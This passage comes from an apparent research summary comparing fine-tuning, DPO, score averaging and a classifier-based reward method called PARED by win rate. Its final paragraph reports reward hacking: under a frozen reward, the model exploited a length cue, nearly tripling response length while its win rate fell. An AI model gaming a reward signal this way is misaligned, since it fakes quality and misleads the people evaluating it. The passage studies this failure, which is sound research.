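| Fine-tuning alone | 79.0% | – |
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

PARED did best after fine-tuning, but the comparison is uneven because PARED's features include scores from a much larger language model, which DPO did not have. Without fine-tuning first, PARED did no better than maximising the average of those scores, so the classifier seems to have added little in that case.

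Wiliński and colleagues also tested freezing the reward during training. The classifier had learned that longer responses were more likely to be demonstrations, and the model exploited this by increasing its average response length from 574 to 1,480 tokens. The win rate was 58.1% with the frozen reward, compared with 85.8% when they kept updating the classifier. When they removed length from the features, the frozen reward reached 83.7%, close to the 84.6% with updates. Restricting the reward's inputs therefore made it reusable, but only because the restriction removed the feature the model had exploited.
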